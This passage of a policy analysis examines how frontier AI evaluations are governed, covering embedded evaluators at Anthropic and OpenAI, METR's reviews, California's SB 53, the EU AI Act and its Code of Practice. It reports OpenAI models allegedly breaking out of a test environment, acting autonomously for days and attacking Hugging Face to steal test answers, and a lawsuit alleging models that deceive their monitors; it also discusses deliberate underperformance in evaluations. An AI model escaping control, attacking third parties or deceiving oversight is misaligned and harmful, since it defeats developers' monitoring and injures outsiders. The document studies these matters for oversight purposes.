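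The follow-up gives this case some support. The accord had no dates, but about nine weeks later the companies and a White House task force agreed on several, including the 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor. Stan reports that by the same day the companies must also form the internal team and announce a timetable for their technical controls. They will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January, a softer promise than the others.

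None of these dates determines who may serve as the auditor. METR doesn't take Anthropic's money, so if Anthropic counts METR as its auditor, it will have met the deadline only on a loose reading of "hire". Yet a company that pays a consultancy that defers to it will have met the deadline on the strictest reading. Immature science can't explain the missing rules on conflicts of interest, because barring auditors from reviewing controls they helped design requires no new theory of AI.

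### Evaluators inside the company

Some companies have specified much more than the accord requires. Anthropic says its evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company gives six METR staff equipment, workspace and internal tools, and can't veto their conclusions. It can, however, require redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

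In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. With four organisations, OpenAI comes closer to the range of viewpoints called for in the open letter, while Anthropic has described broader access for one organisation. The agreed scopes matter a good deal because they can limit what an assessor examines, even if it is free to publish everything it finds.

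| Arrangement | What the outsiders could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's assessment inside Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted a lot |
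| OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
| The accord's external auditor | Not specified | Not specified |

The second row shows how much a redaction clause can matter. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help rival developers move faster.

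That's a serious reason, and people worried about a race between AI companies might share it. It also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. Readers can't judge which motive explains a particular redaction, but METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the conclusion rests on trust in METR, but this doesn't resolve Cotra's worry about opaque judgement.

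Earlier arrangements handled redactions differently. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in March, it read the unredacted original and assessed whether Anthropic's reasons for the redactions were good. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from the published version, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He added that the redactions hadn't affected the conclusions and that METR hadn't intended the work as formal oversight.

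The open letter would restrict redactions to critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, under a "time-limited redaction process". This phrase could mean that the company has limited time to request redactions, or that the redactions themselves expire. Under the first meaning, Anthropic could have permanently removed much the same evidence.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a government, and a bank can't dismiss them. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic so far, but nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator's finding would make the company give up a major release.

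### What METR added to Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) as low, up from very low in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report also disclosed a gap of about eleven months in safeguards against biological weapons.

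The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

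Their best guess was that Anthropic had the right answer, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Non-public examples also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

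An outside reviewer may agree with a company that a model's risk is low, but for different reasons, and so may expect a very different level of risk from the next model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, the ability to do great harm and a failure of the safeguards. The company puts these chances at 5%, 1% and 20%, for a total risk of 0.01%. The reviewer accepts the 1% but puts the other two at 50% each, for a total of 0.25%. Both might call their totals low. If the next model is capable enough to raise the chance that it can do great harm from 1% to 50%, the company's total becomes 0.5% and the reviewer's becomes 12.5%.

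METR's November work covered another part of the risk report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

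The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it made the figure sound comfortably below 2, and only someone who had read both versions could point that out. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

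METR's own measurements were no more decisive. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR had shown that the evidence didn't support much confidence on either side of the threshold, but it hadn't uncovered a true number that Anthropic was concealing.

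An outside reader may also change what a company finds by itself. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and identified three break-ins by its models. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic might have discovered the missing set anyway, but it looked because METR was about to visit.

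## Risk thresholds that companies define, and the US laws that enforce them

METR concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic itself had written. Other developers also write their own thresholds. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow what they write, so a badly worded clause can now lead to a fine.

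### From a test result to a safeguard

A framework links an evaluation result to a risk level, and the level to a set of safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with cutoffs it set in advance. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores and any other evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's top leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group.

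If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three sets of hacking tests. In one, the model had to attack simulated networks in 15 scenarios, and it completed 12, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The model got 16 attempts at each scenario and passed if it succeeded at least once, so OpenAI was much less likely to miss an ability that shows up only occasionally than with a single attempt.

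GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's marks on all three sets. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. It applied the High safeguards because it couldn't rule out that capability.

OpenAI chose the tests, pass marks and safeguards, and judged the result itself. Companies can still fail to comply when thresholds are more precise. According to Gallagher, xAI set a numerical limit and, a week later, released a model that exceeded it.

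### What SB 53 requires

California's law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

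A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of third parties and the risks of using its models internally. If the company doesn't follow its framework, only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that skipped two promised assessments of one model might have committed one violation or two.

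Applied to the six questions for an evaluation duty, the statute gives these answers:

| Question | What SB 53 settles | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| What activity? | An assessment of catastrophic risk | Whether the assessment includes running tests |
| By whom? | The developer, which must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part | Whether to use any, and how independent they must be |
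| When? | The company must publish its report by the time it deploys the model | How early the assessment must start |
| On which model? | New frontier models and substantially modified ones | How to determine what counts as substantially modified |
| To what standard? | The company's own framework | Nearly everything |
| Reported to whom? | The public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services for risks from internal use | How much detail to put in a summary |

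SB 53 improves on the voluntary commitments by setting a deadline for publication. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the release, and none of its commitments had set a date. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a model. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, whatever the company calls the release.

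The one exception is for a model that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google had described its "experimental" release as a way to collect feedback, so a company in its position might try to rely on that exception, but it would have difficulty doing so with hundreds of millions of users.

SB 53 defines a frontier model by the number of computing operations used to train it, including any later training, so a model remains covered after a better one is released. This also avoids the problem with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI excluded from safety reporting because its other models were better.

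The drafters were precise mainly about which companies and models the law covers. They defined twelve terms, including "property", but not "assessment", "third-party evaluator" or "substantially modified". A firm could therefore write a framework that promises a note by three employees as its assessment. If the framework addressed all ten subjects the law requires, the firm would have a legal duty to produce that note. The firm would also have to publish the framework, and the law relies on the risk of embarrassment in front of customers, journalists and staff to discourage weak frameworks.

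An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required companies to disclose more about their testing than the final law does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of that draft, calls the bill a "light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Still, the July draft would have required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and explain how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. Companies would also have had to disclose how long third parties had a model before release, whether those parties were independent, and what limits the company put on their work. The committee proposed adding annual outside audits from 2030. The law Newsom signed includes none of these requirements and asks only for a summary of "the extent to which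 third-party evaluators were involved".

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither prohibition covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

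The good-faith exception protects only statements. If a company honestly and reasonably misreads its own framework, skips a safeguard and announces that it has complied, the announcement would be lawful. But the company would still have failed to follow its framework, and the statute has no good-faith exception for that failure. A court might consider good faith when setting the penalty.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

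The first public dispute under the law began within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex release. A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the risk and required safeguards for each threshold. For High cybersecurity capability, these include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which OpenAI requires "for large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model with aims of its own from escaping or sabotaging the company's work while employees are using it.

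The reason, according to the column on risk, is that a model that could get around OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. But OpenAI begins that sentence with "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

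The clause therefore has two possible readings:

- Cyber-only reading: if a model has High cyber capability and OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale, OpenAI must have the misalignment safeguards.
- Autonomy reading: OpenAI must have them only if the model meets both of those conditions and also has long-range autonomy.

OpenAI said in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and would make this clearer in later versions. Because it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, it concluded that the framework did not require the safeguards.

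The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, which measure something related to the ability in question, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold, so it used proxies such as TerminalBench.

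The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, who isn't a neutral reader because he is general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, including the new AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

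### Which reading the text supports

The cyber-only reading fits the table better. OpenAI made this safeguard conditional on large-scale internal deployment, and if it had also wanted autonomy as a condition, that was the obvious place to put it. The autonomy reading would also make the entry nearly redundant, because under long-range autonomy in the framework, OpenAI already plans to require a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any category. The cybersecurity entry was presumably meant to add something, since the entry for High biological capability doesn't mention misalignment.

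An appendix to the framework creates a bigger difficulty for OpenAI. It lists several claims the company can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are adequate. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with evaluations showing that the model can't act autonomously. So the requirement still applies to a model that can't act autonomously, and OpenAI can meet it by demonstrating that inability.

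OpenAI's reading has some support. OpenAI called the safeguards "guidelines" and the appendix illustrative. The safeguards also exist to reduce a risk that OpenAI described as depending on autonomy, and guarding against an escape is pointless if the model can't attempt one. But this argument from purpose works only if the model lacks autonomy, which OpenAI had no robust way to measure.

In practice, then, the two readings differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof:

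| What the evidence shows | Cyber-only reading | Autonomy reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has long-range autonomy | OpenAI must have the safeguards | OpenAI must have the safeguards |
| Nobody can tell | OpenAI must have the safeguards | OpenAI can argue that nothing has triggered the requirement |
| The model clearly lacks it | OpenAI can meet the requirement by documenting this | OpenAI has no requirement to meet |

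The public evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex was closest to the middle row. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a benchmark run by the security company Irregular.

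OpenAI treated similar doubts in opposite ways. It applied the High cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out the capability, but it didn't apply the misalignment safeguards because weak tests hadn't shown autonomy. If it had been equally cautious in both cases, it would have applied the same safeguards under either reading.

OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. So OpenAI probably didn't do what it had promised, on the more natural reading of its framework. A court would also have some reason to interpret the clause against OpenAI because OpenAI drafted it.

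Whether OpenAI broke the law is harder to determine. The Midas Project assumed that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow in February, but OpenAI has since designated a different document. A court might also decide that the clause was too unclear to justify a penalty. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the clause before the release, since SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

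### The models that attacked Hugging Face

Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The disputed safeguards were supposed to prevent roughly this kind of behavior. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and they reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

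The attack is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex because newer, stronger models carried it out, but it does show that the clause addressed a real danger. It also makes the February ambiguity irrelevant to the July models. Those models had High cyber capability and, on any ordinary understanding, long-range autonomy, so OpenAI would have needed the safeguards on either reading.

OpenAI might still argue that a test isn't a "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase the framework doesn't define. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to California's later complaint, and that seems enough to count as large-scale. It is less clear whether running a model in a test counts as deploying it. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and hadn't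 covered every run in which a model used tools.

The July attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches it if it can build working exploits for unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading put the July models over the threshold, but conceded that "all severity levels" left OpenAI room to argue that the models would first have to show a more severe kind of exploit. That argument doesn't affect the second criterion. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had reached Critical.

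In August, OpenAI reported that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical risk level. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the designation, OpenAI's first at that level. In the meantime, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some Astra training continued under stricter security.

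That was a substantial response, but it falls short of what many people would understand by "halt further development". The framework can be read to allow it, because OpenAI promised to halt only until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On a literal reading, OpenAI could lift the halt once it had written the standard down, even if some safeguards were not yet in place. Nolan's sources understood the promise as a pause until OpenAI had worked out better controls.

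### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. It covers the risks of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes three risk tiers for each except manipulation, where its approach is still "exploratory".

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegations that OpenAI then ignored the tiers and has broken SB 53 at least three times this year. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and assigned none of them a tier for any of the four risks.

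OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. The company had published evaluations of these models under the Preparedness Framework.

That answer is fairly good for two of the four risks. The description of Tier 3 for cyber offence is almost word for word the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 2 closely follows High. The biological tiers match in the same way. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, anyone with both documents could work out that it belonged in Tier 3, so leaving out a label of this kind withholds very little information. For manipulation, OpenAI had never defined separate tiers to assign.

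Loss of control is the serious omission, since SB 53 itself lists a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk, so readers have no result to translate into a loss-of-control tier. The framework does cover related abilities, such as self-improvement and undermining safeguards, but evaluating those wouldn't show which tier a model had reached.

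OpenAI can again point to its wording, since it promised to estimate risks with the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It promised to report the results of its risk assessments, but did not explicitly promise to include a tier number. Those caveats don't explain OpenAI's silence. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under this framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result. If it didn't, it needs a reason why an assessment was inappropriate or impracticable for Astra, weeks after its models had broken out of a test environment.

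The maximum penalty is $3 million if each of the three releases is one violation, or $12 million if each release is a separate violation for each of the four risks. Gallagher, who drew on the Midas Project's tracking, gave OpenAI's valuation earlier in 2026 as $730 billion. Even the larger penalty is less than 0.002% of that.

The framework's section on safety mitigations doesn't assign particular safeguards to particular tiers, although Forlini describes each tier as if it came with its own mitigations. In that section, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The section has no counterpart to the clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI had given the state a different document to enforce before anyone could have tested that clause in court.

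### Two frameworks at one company

Anthropic had already separated its legal framework from its voluntary one. It endorsed SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy was then the most detailed set of if-then commitments from any leading developer. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner". It defined risk tiers but attached no binding mitigations to them.

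| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To satisfy SB 53 | To set out Anthropic's own safety commitments |
| Risk levels | Tiers | Capability thresholds |
| What follows from a level | No binding mitigation | Detailed safeguards |
| If Anthropic departs from it | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Mainly criticism |

Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic rewrote the scaling policy as well.

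A company may keep two documents for an innocent reason: if it faces a penalty for every departure from its plans, it will want to promise the state only what it is certain to do and put its more ambitious aims elsewhere. If SB 53 had made the scaling policy binding, Anthropic might have weakened it sooner. But with two documents, the law enforces the least demanding promises, and the public may mistake the voluntary policy for the binding one. As Gallagher notes, an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass the company, because it designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

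SB 53 does, however, prohibit misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the document the company files under the statute. If Anthropic announced that it had followed its voluntary scaling policy when it knew it hadn't, the announcement could be a violation even if departing from the policy wasn't.

The attorney general could also argue, more boldly, that a scaling policy is a framework whatever its title, because it fits the statute's definition of one as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI's statement that its two documents "together describe" its practices supports this reading. However, the law requires a developer to publish "a" framework, which suggests that one is enough and that the company may choose which. No court has ruled on the question.

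### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Like California's law, New York's makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, so it shares the weakness that companies write their own standards. Its main addition is a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, which *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives as 72 hours. California usually allows 15 days. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

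Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years earlier than the California committee had proposed.

An auditor with access to internal records could settle some disputes quickly. For the missing tiers, the auditor could check whether OpenAI had assessed Astra for loss of control but not published the result. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would be harder to settle, because the facts were mostly public and the disagreement was about what a clause meant. The auditor would have to choose an interpretation, and a company that pays its auditor might prefer one who agrees with its own. An annual audit can also come many months after a release, so it may be more useful for discouraging future breaches than for preventing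 the current one.

### Deception law and safety claims

The attorney general doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. But on 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older, more general laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges violations of its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and is asking the court to end what it calls a public nuisance.

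California's case against OpenAI rests partly on what the company told people about safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls its promises deceptive, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI trained and evaluated dangerous models that ignore instructions, try to deceive the systems monitoring them and attack third parties. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, although it admitted to more than 80 when investigators asked.

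OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. The court hasn't ruled on any of this.

SB 53 is poorly suited to an event like the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe, and the attackers, who read five customer datasets, caused nothing on that scale. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could dispute nearly every term in that test.

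For a claim of fraud under the Unfair Competition Law, a California court considers whether the public was likely to be misled, and the state doesn't have to prove that the company intended it. An ambiguous promise can therefore create legal risk for the company that made it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's defence was that it had always meant the narrower reading. That defence would be weaker against a claim of deception if ordinary readers would have understood the broader one.

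Vague safety promises carry less legal risk for companies than precise ones. "We take safety seriously" is hard to prove false, and courts often treat such statements as sales talk. A reported number of loss-of-control incidents is much easier to check, though the parties may still dispute what qualifies as losing control. The law therefore gives companies some reason to avoid precise safety claims. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish something, but what they publish doesn't have to be precise.

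The penalties also differ. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued, so it would take 400 violations to equal the maximum penalty for one breach of SB 53. But courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading claim, so the total could be large for a product with millions of users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a court order to change its practices. Either could matter more than the fines to a company of OpenAI's size.

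The Federal Trade Commission could bring a similar case under its power to stop deceptive practices. The commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. It has long used this power against companies that broke published promises about privacy and data security, but it doesn't seem to have done so yet against a frontier developer over a promise to evaluate its models.

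## What European Union law requires as model evaluation

SB 53 and deception law mostly hold a developer to its own words, whereas lawmakers wrote the evaluation duty in the European Union's AI Act. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires a provider (roughly, a developer that puts its model on the EU market) to "perform model evaluation" with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing.

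The duty applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

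Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* inserts the Act's definitions into the text of the article, which makes undefined terms easy to find. Article 3 defines "provider", "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk", but the Act does not define "model evaluation", "adversarial testing" or "state of the art".

The Act is clearer about timing. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for a model to be evaluated "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, and they guide its interpretation but don't create duties. Article 3 defines placing on the market as the first supply in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Google's free "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as placing it on the market.

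The recital is less strict about who does the testing. It allows adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", so a company that relies only on the Act can argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

"Standardised" and "state of the art" can also conflict. A method usually becomes standard after years of use, by which time researchers may have moved on to a better one.

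### A standard that moves

The phrase "state of the art" makes the duty stricter over time without any amendment to the Act. OpenAI has allowed 16 attempts at each hacking test, so a developer that gave its model only one today would have trouble calling its method state of the art, though the same test might have been acceptable in 2023.

If the standard is whatever the leading companies do, they can keep it low by all testing lightly. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected that approach to a similar phrase in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a product liability case. A producer could escape liability if "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" hadn't allowed anyone to discover the defect. The Court held that this meant the most advanced knowledge, whatever the industry's own safety practices, provided it was accessible at the time. As an example of inaccessible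 knowledge, the Court's adviser in the case described research published only in Chinese in a regional journal, which nobody could expect a European producer to have read.

Article 55 uses a different phrase, and German lawyers in particular distinguish the two. In a 1978 ruling on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Constitutional Court described three levels of technical standard. The generally accepted rules of technology are what most practitioners follow. The state of the art is the forefront of technical development, which most practitioners may not have reached yet. The state of science and technology can require precautions that nobody yet knows how to build. Article 55 is most naturally read as setting the middle level.

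A standard of this kind can only be as good as the field it refers to. If Cotra is right about how immature the science is, a company could run a state-of-the-art evaluation for loss of control and still learn very little from it.

### How the Court of Justice reads undefined terms

The Court of Justice has final authority to interpret Article 55. In *CILFIT* (1982), it explained that EU law has its own terminology, that all language versions are equally authentic, and that a reader must interpret each provision in context and in light of the law's objectives. If a law doesn't define a word, the Court usually starts from the word's everyday meaning.

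For example, a consumer directive gave people who bought services at a distance a right to cancel, but exempted "transport services" without defining them. The online car-hire firm easyCar claimed the exemption, and Britain's Office of Fair Trading argued that hiring out a car isn't a transport service. In 2005 the Court sided with easyCar, reasoning that in everyday language transport includes providing the means of getting somewhere. It also reasoned that the exemption existed to protect businesses that lose money when customers cancel at the last minute, as car-hire firms do. The Court took the same approach to Volkswagen's emissions software.

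Under this approach, the imaginary firm whose three employees filed a note would almost certainly lose. Article 55 refers to protocols, tools and adversarial testing "of the model", so somebody has to run the model. The evaluation is also meant to find systemic risks.

The Court's approach is much less helpful for deciding how much testing is enough. The Court also holds that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, which would help a company that the Commission fined over a borderline evaluation. The Court hasn't ruled on Article 55, and a case could take years to reach it.

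### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the missing detail. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, and the rules on evaluation are mostly in Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.

Its glossary ranks levels of quality much as the German ladder does. "Best practice" is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. "State of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", so a company can't defend a weak test by showing that its rivals run the same one.

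The glossary defines "model evaluation" less precisely, as "a systemic risk assessment technique". Taken alone, that definition would cover nearly anything, including the three employees' note, but the requirements that follow are more specific.

Measure 3.2 lists eight kinds of evaluation as examples, including question sets, benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies. A company can choose among them, but it must do open-ended testing, which means exploring the model for behaviour that nobody predicted. Appendix 3.3 also requires a company to test its safeguards against deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as training the model to stop refusing requests.

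**Rigour.** Evaluations must have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test itself), external validity (it says something about behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. The glossary suggests ways to show each one, which for internal validity include large enough samples, measures of statistical power and keeping test questions out of the training data. It sets no minimum sample size, so a company would have to calculate whether its own sample is large enough. For example, 520 prompts would be hard to defend as enough to rule out a harm that occurs once in a thousand requests.

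**Elicitation.** Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of missing an ability, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and test it with the tools it will have in ordinary use. If customers will let a model operate a computer, a test that only asks it questions isn't enough. The European Commission cites this passage of the appendix in its guidance on AI agents.

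The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) used the appendix as a standard for assessing what eight developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba, had reported about their own elicitation. It recorded details such as flexible computing limits in hacking tests and results based on five attempts at a question.

The Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular danger. A doctorate or three years of relevant work would indicate either. The teams must also have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and the Code says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Giving a team the model two days before launch would probably not meet this requirement. Teams also need adequate access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

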